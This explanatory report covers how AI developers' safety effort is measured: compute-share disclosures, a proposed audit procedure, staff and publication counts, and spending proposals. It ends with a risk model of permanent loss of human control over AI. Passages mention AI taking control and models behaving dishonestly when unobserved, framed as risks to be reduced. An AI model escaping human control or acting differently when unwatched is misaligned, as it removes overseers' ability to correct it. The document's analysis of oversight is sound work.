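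The think tank IFP would classify the work by danger instead. It would identify which automated AI research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, incentives would push its compute and talent away from that activity and towards either wider use of existing AI or research that makes automation safer. An auditor might then not have to decide whether an ordinary dual-purpose project is mainly about safety, provided the project avoided the dangerous activities. But IFP's approach would not measure the share of compute that goes to safety, and it groups work on society's resilience to AI with work on the models themselves.

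### How a company could log and disclose its compute

A definition is only useful if someone can apply it to what a company's chips are doing. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), published on the same day as Westover and Sheffield's definition, gives a four-step procedure for doing this.

**Logging.** The company keeps a database of all the compute it uses, measured in GPU-hours. Each entry records who ran the job, on what type of chip and when. Entries for research jobs also include the code and datasets, and link to any AI agent that launched the job and any jobs or agents that the job started. These links matter more as AI does more of the research, because one human instruction can set off a long chain of jobs. Entries for inference record the model, the amount of text and whether the output feeds into training. They include a transcript unless the company has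 agreed not to retain the customer's data. Entries for monitoring link to the jobs being monitored.

The company converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. Otherwise, a safety team with many old chips would appear to have more compute than it does. AI and human reviewers then sort the jobs into capabilities and non-capabilities work. Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. That covers experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and any inference that supports these. The company also estimates how much of its compute was idle, including spare chips, chips that were down and new racks not yet in use.

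**Disclosure.** The company would publish the shares regularly, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, its conversion rates between chips, its likely error and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe a random sample of, for example, 30 of its non-capabilities projects, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. Dean and Larsen want the figures to appear where misreporting has consequences. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of large AI developers, then move to financial filings or a dedicated regulation.

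**Audit.** An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

The random sample is drawn from compute labelled non-capabilities, where a company would have to put any capabilities work it wanted to hide from a limit. If 10% of that compute really belonged to capabilities projects, a sample of 30 would include at least one of them 96% of the time. If only 2% did, the chance would be 45%. The check also depends on honest descriptions, because a reader has to recognise a mislabelled project from a short account of it.

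Dean and Larsen show what a disclosure might look like. The numbers are an illustration and do not come from any company's records.

| Use of compute in the example | Share |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer traffic later used in training | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
| Non-capabilities research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

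Dean and Larsen describe the 2% as part of the compute that serves customers, but the shares add up to 100% only if the 2% is counted separately from the 19%. They add the 2% to the 64% when calculating the capabilities total, because training on what a model wrote for customers can improve the next model.

This imaginary company could report very different safety shares without changing anything it does:

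| What the company counts as safety | Out of | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Non-capabilities research | All compute | 4% |
| Non-capabilities research | Research compute | 5.9% |
| Non-capabilities research and classifiers | All compute | 8% |
| Non-capabilities research, plus dual-purpose work worth 10% of all compute | Research compute | 21% |

The last row assumes that 10 of the 64 points of capabilities work also improve safety, which is a guess. All four rows are somewhat generous because non-capabilities research can include narrow product development.

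The 5.9% in the second row nearly matches Anthropic's 6%, and it uses the same kind of total and a similar rule for dual-purpose work. The match does not confirm Anthropic's figure, because the example came out two months after the disclosure and Dean and Larsen may have used Anthropic's number as a guide.

### How accurate an audit would have to be

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic procedure could withstand a determined company. A real slowdown would give developers strong reasons to evade it, and the two list ways a developer might try. They worry most about compute outside the company's own records and capabilities work under a false label. A company could do either without an outright lie. A manager who knows that safety projects are exempt from a limit will tend to describe a borderline project as safety, and researchers will learn to propose projects that can be described that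 way.

They argue that, with additional measures, an audit could limit the error to about 6% even under significant pressure of this kind. The summary of their argument doesn't specify what the 6% is a percentage of, which matters a great deal when measuring a safety share.

If the error is 6% of all compute, the company in the example could report 4% for non-capabilities research when the true figure was anything from zero to 10%. If the error is 6% of the capabilities total, it equals 3.8% of all compute, nearly as much as the safety research. The 4% would be reliable only if the auditor could measure each category to within 6% of its own size, which would put the true figure between 3.8% and 4.2%. This last reading is the least likely, because Dean and Larsen designed the audit to catch hidden capabilities work, and a company could hide a good deal of that work in a small category.

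An error of 6% of all compute would be tolerable for their purpose. In their example of a company that has slowed down, capabilities work falls from 66% of compute to 20%. Even if the true figure were 26%, an auditor could be confident that the company had cut back heavily. But if a company reported Anthropic's level of safety research, the same error might leave the auditor unable to rule out that it did none. A rule that capped capabilities work would therefore be much easier to enforce than one that required a few per cent of compute for safety.

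Larsen and Dean (2026) say in the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that they published quickly because of the urgency and are not very confident in any given detail. The 6% error figure comes from an argument about what an audit could achieve, and nobody has yet tried the procedure on a real company.

### Outside checks on Anthropic's figure

Anthropic described its measurements as prototypes when it published the 6% figure. IT之家 reports that comparisons between companies still lacked a common method and independent verification. Anthropic planned to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measurements such as these. In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had begun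 working with such evaluators. This makes it possible to check later figures, but doesn't verify the July figure.

METR had already spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR reviewed records that included data on training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR wanted to know whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace. This is a separate question from how much compute went to safety, so the assessment can't be cited as support for the 6% figure. It does show that Anthropic is willing to let outsiders see some of the records needed to check that figure.

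According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. A company could raise the same objection to disclosing a breakdown of its research compute, since a list of projects and their sizes would show competitors what it considers promising. Dean and Larsen's 30 project descriptions cover non-capabilities work, where there should be less to hide. But an auditor checking for false labels would have to see the capabilities projects too, and readers might have to take the auditor's word for the result.

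METR handled the problem by negotiating the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A compute auditor could do the same, which would at least let readers see how much of the conclusion rested on withheld evidence.

### Figures from other developers

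OpenAI's 20% figures for its 2023 promise and its monitoring overhead are not shares of current research compute. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining loss going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any post-training, so it falls as models improve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gave Anthropic's curve in response on December 4.

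Loss curves help outsiders follow the pace of development, and Kaplan notes that developers rarely share such data. But the curves show only the result of capabilities work, not how the company used the rest of its compute. Two developers could publish identical curves even if one gave safety ten times as much compute as the other.

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai separated research compute from inference in the accounts they published for their share sales. To calculate what share of that research compute went to safety, each company would have to sort its research jobs as Anthropic did. The results would be comparable only if all the companies treated dual-purpose work the same way.

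## Counts of safety staff and safety papers

Developers publish so little about their compute that outsiders have tried to measure safety work by counting people and papers instead. They can do this from public team pages, job adverts and research papers. The results vary even more than the compute figures, mostly because each counter defined who works on safety differently.

### The 3.4% count

The best-known count of safety staff comes from a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026). Olson called the staffing figures "a rough estimate". According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short commentary on the column, Olson counted roughly 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The four companies had more than 11,000 employees, so the safety share was 3.4%.

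Mentat puts OpenAI's safety staff at about 200 and xAI's at two or three. If both figures come from the same count, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together had about 170. Mentat also notes that the counting method is undisclosed and that "safety" could cover alignment research, attacking models to find their weaknesses, trust and safety, or policy. The division is correct, but nobody outside Bloomberg can repeat the count.

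The total of 11,000 is easier to check than the 373. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) gives OpenAI about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and Anthropic about 1,500. A month earlier, Olson's *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees* (2026) gave the higher Anthropic figure in its title and described OpenAI's workforce as double the size, or about 4,000. Depending on which figures are used, Google DeepMind and xAI would need 4,500 to 5,500 employees between them for the total to reach 11,000. A true total of 10,000 or 12,000 would only move the safety share to 3.7% or 3.1%, so almost all the uncertainty in the share comes from the 373.

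OpenAI's 200 safety staff would be 4.4% of its 4,500 employees. The company planned to have 8,000 employees by the end of 2026, with the new hires going mainly to product development, engineering, research and sales, according to Intelligibberish. At that size, 200 safety staff would be 2.5% of employees, and OpenAI would need about 355 to keep the share at 4.4%.

### What the companies told a survey

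The companies could supply these numbers themselves, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, has asked them to. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers on their safety practices, partly from a survey. For the July edition, the institute asked each company for the approximate number of full-time equivalents on its technical safety teams. It told them to count each person once, under their main team, and to separate work on the safety of current products from research on future risks.

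Only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number, "10+". Its team works on immediate product safety, such as preventing users from tricking a model into harmful answers. OpenAI named two leaders and eight subteams or projects, from interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) to automating alignment research. Anthropic listed teams for alignment, interpretability, safeguards and testing for dangerous abilities. Meta also named teams without giving their sizes. The published survey contains no answer from Google DeepMind to this question.

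xAI did not return the survey. The Future of Life Institute reported no evidence of a meaningful safety team there, a judgement based on public material collected up to early June. That fits a team of two or three people, although a team that published nothing would also be hard to find this way.

OpenAI and Anthropic could easily have counted the members of the teams they named. They may have withheld the counts because the numbers looked small or because they don't want rivals to know how they deploy their researchers, but the survey doesn't show which.

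### A census from agendas and published work

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists organisations across the whole field and estimates the full-time equivalents at each. It gives about 600 people in technical AI safety in September 2025, up from 300 in 2022, and about 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, up from 100. A curve fitted to the technical figures since 2010 rises by 21% a year, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute spending has been growing three- or fourfold a year.

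The technical list has 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. The UK's AI Security Institute has 50, more than any company. xAI is not listed. The three companies have 85 technical safety staff in the census, compared with about 370 in Olson's count six months later.

The companies also rank differently in the two counts. OpenAI has the smallest team of the three in the census, but if Mentat's split is right, Olson found more safety staff at OpenAI than at Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined. Olson's figure is about 2.4 times the census figure for those two companies and 13 times for OpenAI. Six months of hiring can't plausibly explain the difference at OpenAI, so Olson must have included many employees there whose work the census left out, probably people who work on the safety of current products.

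The census found organisations through a web search and Google's Gemini Deep Research tool, and estimated their safety staff from their websites. For the large developers, the estimates were based on research agendas and published work, and covered teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability. This method would largely miss teams that publish little. It also excluded researchers who split their time between safety and other work, although a count in full-time equivalents would normally include them as fractions.

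Readers reported both undercounts and overcounts in the comments. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic group that the census lists with 10 people, put the true number at 18. They also objected that the census measures employment at organisations that call themselves safety organisations, and that it misses many Chinese groups. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there did relevant work. The compiler accepted much of this criticism.

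Errors in opposite directions partly cancel out in the total of 600 but not in the estimate for a single company, so the figure of 15 for OpenAI would deserve little trust without other evidence.

### Departures from OpenAI in 2024

A year earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left OpenAI in April 2024, gave a similar number in an interview for *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). He said that about 30 people at the company had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning future systems that could do most economically valuable work, and that only about 16 of them remained by August.

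Goldman names ten people who had left that year, including the two leaders of the Superalignment team. Kokotajlo brings the total to 11 of the roughly 14 departures, so most of the drop doesn't depend on one person's memory. The estimate of how many remained is less certain, because Kokotajlo had been gone for four months and presumably relied on friends still at the company. OpenAI's spokesperson defended the company's safety record but gave no other figure in the statement Goldman reports.

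Kokotajlo's count, which fell from 30 to 16, included only people concerned with the long-term risks of very powerful AI, so the drop doesn't mean that OpenAI lost half its safety staff. Goldman notes that other employees worked on the safety of current models, and that some former members of the Superalignment team had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects. The figures also leave out anyone OpenAI hired to replace those who left.

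Kokotajlo's count of 16 and the census's count of 15 suggest that OpenAI's group of long-term safety specialists stayed about the same size for a year while the company grew. The two counts may not be independent, because the compiler of the census could have read about the departures.

### How the definition changes one company's ratio

The counts for OpenAI are the most complete, so they best show how much the ratio can change with the definition of safety staff. All four rows in the table use the same denominator of 4,500 employees.

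| Who counts as safety staff at OpenAI | People | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Technical researchers in the census | 15 | 0.3% |
| The same, plus the census's governance staff | 25 | 0.6% |
| Safety staff in Olson's count | About 200 | 4.4% |
| The same, plus misuse enforcement, security and policy | About 540 (assumed) | 12% |

The last row is a guess based on a proportion from Anthropic, because nobody has published a count that broad. The 150 engineers Anthropic temporarily moved to security and related work were 7.5% of the roughly 2,000 employees it had in February 2026. If the same proportion of OpenAI's staff worked on misuse enforcement, security and policy, that would be about 340 people. Olson may already have counted some of them, in which case 12% is too high.

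The broadest count is 36 times the narrowest. The first row suits a reader who wants to know how many people are inventing ways to control future systems. The last row suits a regulator interested in how many employees work to prevent harm of any kind, though many of those jobs would exist at a company that had no interest in AI safety. For example, a security engineer who stops thieves from copying a model protects the public but also protects the company's most valuable asset.

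Safety staff counts can also change without hiring. The census's 40 researchers were 2% of Anthropic's workforce. Adding the 150 reassigned engineers would have raised the share to 9.5% during the reassignment. According to Intelligibberish, OpenAI disbanded its seven-member Mission Alignment team in February 2026 and moved the members elsewhere in the company. A count based on team names would fall by seven, whatever work they did next.

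### Job postings

Companies' job postings are another possible source. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson 2026, for Epoch AI) classified the open roles at the leading developers in early March 2026. Research made up 12% of the openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. The share for sales and related work had risen over the previous year from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI.

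The published categories don't separate safety from other research, so the postings don't show what share of openings were for safety. If all safety research falls under research, it made up at most 7% of OpenAI's openings, and surely much less, since that 7% also had to include capabilities research. This limit doesn't cover security and policy jobs, which would come under other headings.

Denain and Hutcheson also report that OpenAI's 21 openings for chip development were 3% of its listed roles, which implies about 700 openings. On that basis, it was advertising about 50 research jobs and 200 sales jobs, so it had about as many sales openings as Olson counted people in safety. xAI, whose safety team reportedly had two or three people, had 27 openings for staff to produce or label training data.

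These comparisons reflect a company's plans more than its current staff. Denain and Hutcheson caution that one advert may lead to ten hires or none. Because the field is so small, companies may also recruit experienced safety researchers through personal contacts, without advertising the job.

### The safety share of each company's publications

Published research offers a second way to estimate safety effort. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. Finke used a language model, Gemini Flash 3, to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then rounded each safety probability to a yes or no and fitted a curve for each company to show how the safety share of its publications changed over time.

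Anthropic's safety share was clearly falling, OpenAI's was rising, and Google DeepMind's seemed to be rising slightly. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company was based mostly on its output around 2023, and that someone judging only by current publications might rank it equal to OpenAI.

The samples are too small to rank the companies with much confidence. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, or about six a year. If three of six posts in a year were about safety, the 90% interval would be 50% plus or minus about 34 percentage points. The fitted curve narrows the interval by using data from neighbouring years, but Finke still found that the companies' intervals overlapped or nearly did.

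The collections also differ, since a company's blog is partly advertising, while DeepMind's index lists ordinary scientific papers. When Finke posted the results to a forum, a reader pointed out that the study had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, which carries much of its safety research. Finke agreed that a new version should include it. The fall in Anthropic's share may therefore partly reflect where the company publishes. Finke suggests another innocent explanation, that Anthropic's product teams had started to publish more.

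### The effect of unpublished research

A more serious problem for any study of this kind is that developers publish more of their safety research than of their capabilities research. They have commercial reasons to keep capabilities research secret, because a better training method is worth less once rivals can copy it. Safety research gives away less and improves the company's reputation. Another commenter on Finke's study argued that frontier developers publish little of the work that improves their language models, so public papers can't show what fraction of their work concerns safety.

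Suppose that safety makes up a fraction f of a company's research projects, and that the company publishes a fraction a of its safety projects and b of the rest. The safety share of its publications is then

$$\frac{f\,a}{f\,a+(1-f)\,b}$$

If 6% of a company's projects are safety projects, and it publishes 80% of those but only 10% of the others, safety makes up 34% of its publications. If it starts publishing only 5% of the others, that figure rises to 51%, even though its safety work hasn't changed.

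Google DeepMind's share is biased in the opposite direction. The company does a lot of scientific research unrelated to chatbots, such as work in biology, and has less reason to hide it. Those papers lower the safety share of its publications, but they have no bearing on how it divides its effort on its Gemini models.

Companies sometimes hold back safety research too. Finke had heard from safety researchers at DeepMind that it was hard to get permission to publish, and Kokotajlo told Goldman about a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on people trying to publish research about AGI risks. If a company suppresses findings that make its models look dangerous, its publications could understate its safety work. Secrecy about capabilities probably has a larger effect, since it covers most of what these companies do, but nobody outside them knows what share of either kind of research gets published.

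Counts of conference papers avoid some of these difficulties because independent reviewers choose the papers. A tracker launched in 2026 covers the three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and uses a language model to classify every accepted paper from its title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure does not include NeurIPS. Over the whole period, 2,328 of 55,794 papers (4.2%) were classified as safety papers.

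Google DeepMind researchers wrote or co-wrote 107 of these safety papers, OpenAI researchers 74 and Anthropic researchers 51. That order is nearly the reverse of the companies' reputations among people who work on safety. It probably reflects publishing habits more than effort, since DeepMind has a strong academic tradition and Anthropic tends to publish on its own websites.

The 8.3% covers all machine-learning research, most of it from universities, so it can't be used as any developer's safety share. It does support the complaint that the census missed many people. Only 150 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 that could be examined in full had a link to a known safety organisation, programme or funder, even though the list of organisations included the big developers. The other 84% came from researchers whom a census of safety organisations would mostly miss. Some of those papers may also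 fall outside a strict definition of safety research, because the tracker counts broad topics such as protecting models against misleading inputs.

### What safety staff cost

Comparing a staff count with compute requires converting the count to dollars. The Bloomberg headline *OpenAI Fills Safety Job Listed at $555,000 With Anthropic Hire* (2026) gives one public salary. A job that makes the news probably pays more than most, but the salary excludes benefits, payroll taxes, office space and company shares, which can be worth more than the salary itself.

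At an assumed full cost of $1 million to $2 million a person, the 373 people in Olson's count would cost $370 million to $750 million a year, or $210 million at $555,000 each. OpenAI's 200 would cost $200 million to $400 million at the higher rates, which is 0.4% to 0.8% of the $50 billion it expected to spend on compute in 2026. Olson wrote that investment in safety roles looks like a rounding error next to the money spent on making AI more powerful. That is a fair description in dollars, and safety's 3.4% share of staff makes it look better funded than it is.

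Payroll is probably a smaller part of the safety budget than compute, however. The 6% of research compute that Anthropic used for safety cost an estimated $27 million to $33 million a week, or $1.4 billion to $1.7 billion over a year at that rate. That is about two to five times the cost of the safety staff at all four companies combined. The headcount is from March and the compute figure is from July, but a few months of hiring would not make up the difference.

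These sums suggest that a lack of money isn't keeping safety teams small. Doubling the safety staff at all four companies would cost about as much as Anthropic spent on compute in three and a half to seven days in the third quarter of 2026. Finding the extra 373 people would be much harder. If they were all technical researchers, they would equal more than 60% of the census's technical list. Companies can hire from one another, as OpenAI did when it filled the $555,000 job with someone from Anthropic, but that doesn't increase the total number of safety staff.

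A developer with plenty of money and few candidates could train people from other fields, as OpenAI hoped to do when it advertised its Superalignment team to machine-learning researchers in 2023. It could also give its current researchers more computing power and AI agents.

### Headcount when AI agents do the research

Headcount becomes a poorer measure each year as AI models take on more of the work. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported the company's estimate that its model was leading that share of the research by August. If people led the other 74%, even a perfect count of staff would leave out the model directing about a quarter of the work.

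The formula for publications also works for agents if f is safety's share of a company's researchers, a is the amount of work each safety researcher does with agents, and b is the amount each of the other researchers does with them. Suppose 6% of researchers work on safety. If agents multiply the output of capabilities researchers by six but only double that of safety researchers, safety's share of the work falls to 2%. If the two multipliers are swapped, it rises to 16%, although safety's share of staff is still 6%.

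Agents may help capabilities research more than safety research at first, because a capabilities experiment often ends in a score, such as the number of coding problems a model solves, and an agent can try hundreds of changes to improve it. A model's honesty when nobody is checking is much harder to score, so a person has to spend more time judging the results. But much of safety research is ordinary programming and experimentation, and OpenAI's list of safety projects in the Future of Life Institute's survey includes one on automating alignment.

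By EconoTimes's reading, AI-driven research took about 12% of Anthropic's research compute in the measured week of July. Under the research spending estimates used for the 6% figure, that was $54 million to $66 million a week, or $2.8 billion to $3.4 billion a year. Anthropic alone was spending roughly four to nine times as much on running AI researchers as all four companies combined would spend on the safety staff in Olson's count. How Anthropic divides its AI researchers between safety and capabilities could matter more than how it divides its employees.

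Companies still need people for work they are unwilling to leave to a model, such as deciding whether an alarm is real or whether a release should go ahead. For those jobs, the useful ratio is the number of staff to the amount of agent activity they oversee. If a company's agents do four times as much work and the number of human reviewers stays the same, each reviewer is responsible for four times as much, even though the safety share of staff hasn't changed.

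## How much proposals and economic models would have developers spend

Anthropic's 6% and the other figures so far show what developers spend on safety, not what adequate safety would cost. That cost depends on how dangerous the models are, how much extra safety work would reduce the danger, and how much danger people are willing to accept.

Regulators in other industries often start by setting an acceptable level of risk. US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour, and manufacturers must spend whatever it takes to meet that limit. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals published in August 2026 by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, makes this comparison. AI has no agreed risk limit, and nobody can reliably measure whether a model would meet one. Most proposals therefore specify a share of spending for safety, which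 outsiders might be able to check.

### Where the proposed percentages come from

The best-known proposal is in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), where 25 researchers, including Bengio and Hinton, called on "major tech companies and public funders" to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. *Science* published the final version of the paper in May 2024.

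The proposed third is a share of spending, including salaries. Bengio and colleagues would have it cover research on controlling advanced AI, but also reducing bias, reflecting the values of the many populations AI will affect, and defending society against influence operations and cyberattacks. OpenAI's research and development expenses in 2025 were about $19 billion, so a third would have been about $6.3 billion. If all of that had gone to chips, it would have paid for nearly 80% of the company's research compute.

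Bengio and colleagues explain the one-third figure only by calling it comparable to companies' funding for AI capabilities. The figure therefore expresses a view about priorities rather than an estimate of what the research would need. A third would equal capabilities funding only if capabilities also received about a third and the rest went to something else.

*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a proposal posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2026, bases its 25% figure on the cost of nuclear power plants. By ptd's account, a lower-bound estimate of safety's share of a plant's capital cost is often 20% to 30%, and 25% is the midpoint. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests of AI ability into one score.

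The trigger of 205 points comes from comparing two disasters. ptd puts the damage from the Chernobyl accident at $700 billion and the damage from a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, arguably the worst AI attack so far, at $3 billion to $6 billion. The strongest public model at the time of the hack scored 169. ptd assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points, because a 5-point gain used to accompany a doubling in the length of task an AI could complete. Chernobyl did 117 to 233 times as much damage as the hack, or 6.9 to 7.9 doublings, so a model capable of causing a disaster on Chernobyl's scale would score 203 to 208.

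ptd admits that the doubling rule is heavily simplified, and calls the whole demand obviously not enough. One forecasting model puts AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything at about 210 points, so the commitment would take effect just before the most dangerous stage. ptd defends it as a modest step that companies might accept, and that would set a precedent for stricter ones.

The nuclear comparison also depends on which cost is measured. *Putting Nuclear Regulatory Costs in Context* (2017), from the American Action Forum, a think tank that considers the industry over-regulated, estimates ongoing regulatory costs at $7.4 million to $15.5 million a year per plant. A one-gigawatt plant that runs 90% of the time and sells power at an assumed $40 per megawatt-hour earns about $315 million a year, so those costs would be 2% to 5% of its revenue. This figure could be used to argue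 that AI developers already spend enough on safety.

These figures reflect what nuclear operators paid to meet standards using equipment that engineers knew how to build. A quarter of a reactor's cost might pay for a containment building and backup cooling. AI developers would be paying largely for research into methods that don't exist yet, and using a quarter of a developer's compute for that research might produce a solution or several years of failed experiments.

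In an example from AI Futures Project, the US government would require developers to devote at least 70% of their total compute to serving outside customers and at least 25% to safety research whose results they publish, leaving at most 5% for capabilities. The group would have regulators adjust these numbers once they see how fast AI is improving. It would begin with a safety minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies in effect used it all for capabilities.

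Dean and Larsen, writing for the same group in November, proposed limiting capabilities work directly. Their example uses a 20% cap, which is one setting on an interactive slider. They estimate that a stricter 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay very rapid AI self-improvement by about a year. They think a year is probably too little to prevent AI from taking control, so they want governments to use that time to agree on something more durable. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly all such limits depend on audited disclosure of how companies use their compute.

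| Proposal | Share | Of what | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | At least one-third for safety and ethics | Research and development budget | Chosen, as comparable to capabilities funding |
| ptd | 25% for safety at 205 ECI points | Compute | Borrowed from nuclear capital costs |
| AI Futures Project | At least 25% for safety and 70% for customers | All compute | Chosen as an example |
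| Dean and Larsen | At most 15% to 20% for capabilities | All compute | Chosen; delay estimated for 15% |

The largest percentage in the table, a third of research compute, would require less than the 25% of all compute that AI Futures Project asks for. About 60% of Anthropic's compute went to research in 2025, and a third of that would have been about 20% of the company's total. Anthropic's safety research used roughly 4% of all its compute in July 2026, so a 25% minimum would require about six times as much.

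Safety research may also get only a small part of the compute that a cap on capabilities frees. In Dean and Larsen's example, cutting capabilities from 66% of compute to 20% frees 46 percentage points. Customers get 32 of them, and non-capabilities research and the classifiers that screen for misuse get 7 each. Non-capabilities research rises from 4% to 11% of all compute, less than a threefold increase. Its share of research compute rises more, from 6% to 37%, mainly because capabilities research shrinks so much.

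### Gan's model

Gan's 2026 model compares what different amounts of safety compute would achieve. It covers one developer during a dangerous period that starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months. The developer gives 50% of its compute to capabilities research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers.

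The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its probability at any moment depends on this quantity, called the hazard:

$$\lambda=\left[h(F)+k(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-S}$$

Here F is the capability of the best model and Ḟ is how fast that capability improves. The h term is the danger of keeping a model that capable in use for another month. The k term is the danger of each step up in capability, however slowly the developer takes it. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. If H is the total hazard over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

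Safety knowledge grows faster when safety research gets a larger share of compute, s, but with diminishing returns. Its growth, relative to growth at the 5% share, is

$$y(s)=\frac12+\frac12\sqrt{\frac{s}{5\%}}$$

At a 5% safety share, half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, such as what a company learns from watching its released models. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute, so doubling that share to 10% speeds up learning by only 21%.

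A regulator then chooses the split that makes catastrophe least likely, subject to two limits. No level of capability can arrive more than 12 months late, since a rival might otherwise overtake the developer. Customers also can't lose more than a set amount of service, where service depends on how much compute serves them and how good the models are. In the main case, that limit is 11.5% of the service they would have received during the dangerous period, or about two months of average service.

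### Who gives up the compute

Developers have to take extra safety compute from either serving customers or capabilities research. If they take it from serving customers, AI improves on the same schedule, but customers get less service in the meantime.

Taking resources for safety work from capabilities research slows AI progress, and each percentage point taken delays the end of the period by about three days. Safety researchers then learn more before each new level of capability arrives, but people are also exposed to each level for longer. In the main case, the extra learning matters more, so a point taken from capabilities research reduces the hazard by 25% more than a point taken from serving customers.

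Customers lose out whether the compute is taken from them or from capabilities research, because slower research makes them wait longer for better models and for the chips that the research will release once it is finished. If customers could use all those chips, they would end up with 95% of the compute, so they would lose a lot from the delay. Taking compute from customers would then cut about a third more hazard per unit of service lost than taking it from research. If customers could never use more than their original 45%, they would lose less from the delay, and research would be the better source by about the same margin. The two sources are equal when customers end up with 63.5%.

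This threshold applies to a company that starts with half its compute in capabilities research. When the starting share is above 64%, the company gives up so little by slowing that research a given amount that Gan finds it the better source of compute, however much customers can use. Estimates of Anthropic's research share range from 60% to 73%, so they fall on both sides of 64%. The higher estimate supports taking the compute from capabilities research, as Dean and Larsen also propose.

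The answer also depends on how productive safety research is. If it produced less than about 16% of the knowledge assumed in the model, the longer exposure would outweigh the extra learning, and taking a point from customers would reduce the hazard more.

### What produces the fall from 75% to 51%

If customers can lose at most 11.5% of service, a developer can devote a constant 14.8% of compute to safety research, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%. Letting the share vary lowers the probability to 51% with the same loss of service. The varying schedule starts with more than a third of compute in safety research and reduces the share to 5% by the middle of the capability range. It favors early research because knowledge gained early protects against nearly all the later danger, and because early models are weaker, so customers lose less when compute is diverted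 from them.

The table gives the probability of catastrophe for larger sacrifices. The ranges in the last column depend on how much customers can use of the compute freed at the end.

| Service customers lose | Constant safety share, customers pay | Varying share, customers pay | Varying share, capabilities research may also pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 57.7% | 51.0% | 50.1% to 51.0% |
| 34.5% | 40.9% | 36.0% | 28.2% to 33.9% |
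| 69.1% | 31.2% | 30.0% | 14.5% to 21.1% |

Even the largest sacrifice Gan tested leaves about a one-in-seven chance of losing control of AI. If the starting risk really were 75%, none of the tested splits would be adequate by the standards of other industries.

The 75% starting probability is an assumption. AI Futures Project used it "for the sake of example" while explaining how a limit on risk might work, and Gan adopted it. Gan also ran the model with a starting probability of 25%, which the same kind of policy lowered to 14%. The policy cuts the total hazard H by 49% in both runs, so the two results provide the same information about safety compute and differ only because of the starting probability.

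The 49% depends on how fast safety researchers learn, which Gan also had no measurement of. AI Futures Project guessed that careful regulation might reduce the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan treated this as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and set the productivity of safety research to match. At that setting, a year of work at the 5% share removes 64% of all later hazard. Anyone who doubts that a year of safety research could achieve so much also has reason to doubt the fall to 51%.

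The results also depend on the shape of the learning curve. Raising the safety share from 5% to 14.8% speeds up learning by 36% under a square-root curve, but would speed it up by only 12% under a fifth-root curve, one of the alternatives Gan considers. If extra compute produced no extra learning, moving it from customers to safety work would leave the probability at 75%.

In the main version, knowledge also never becomes outdated as models get more capable, and the danger ends when the period does. The developer follows the regulator's split exactly, and the regulator can see how the developer uses every chip. The numbers follow from these assumptions and are not measurements of risk. Gan calls them a conditional scenario.

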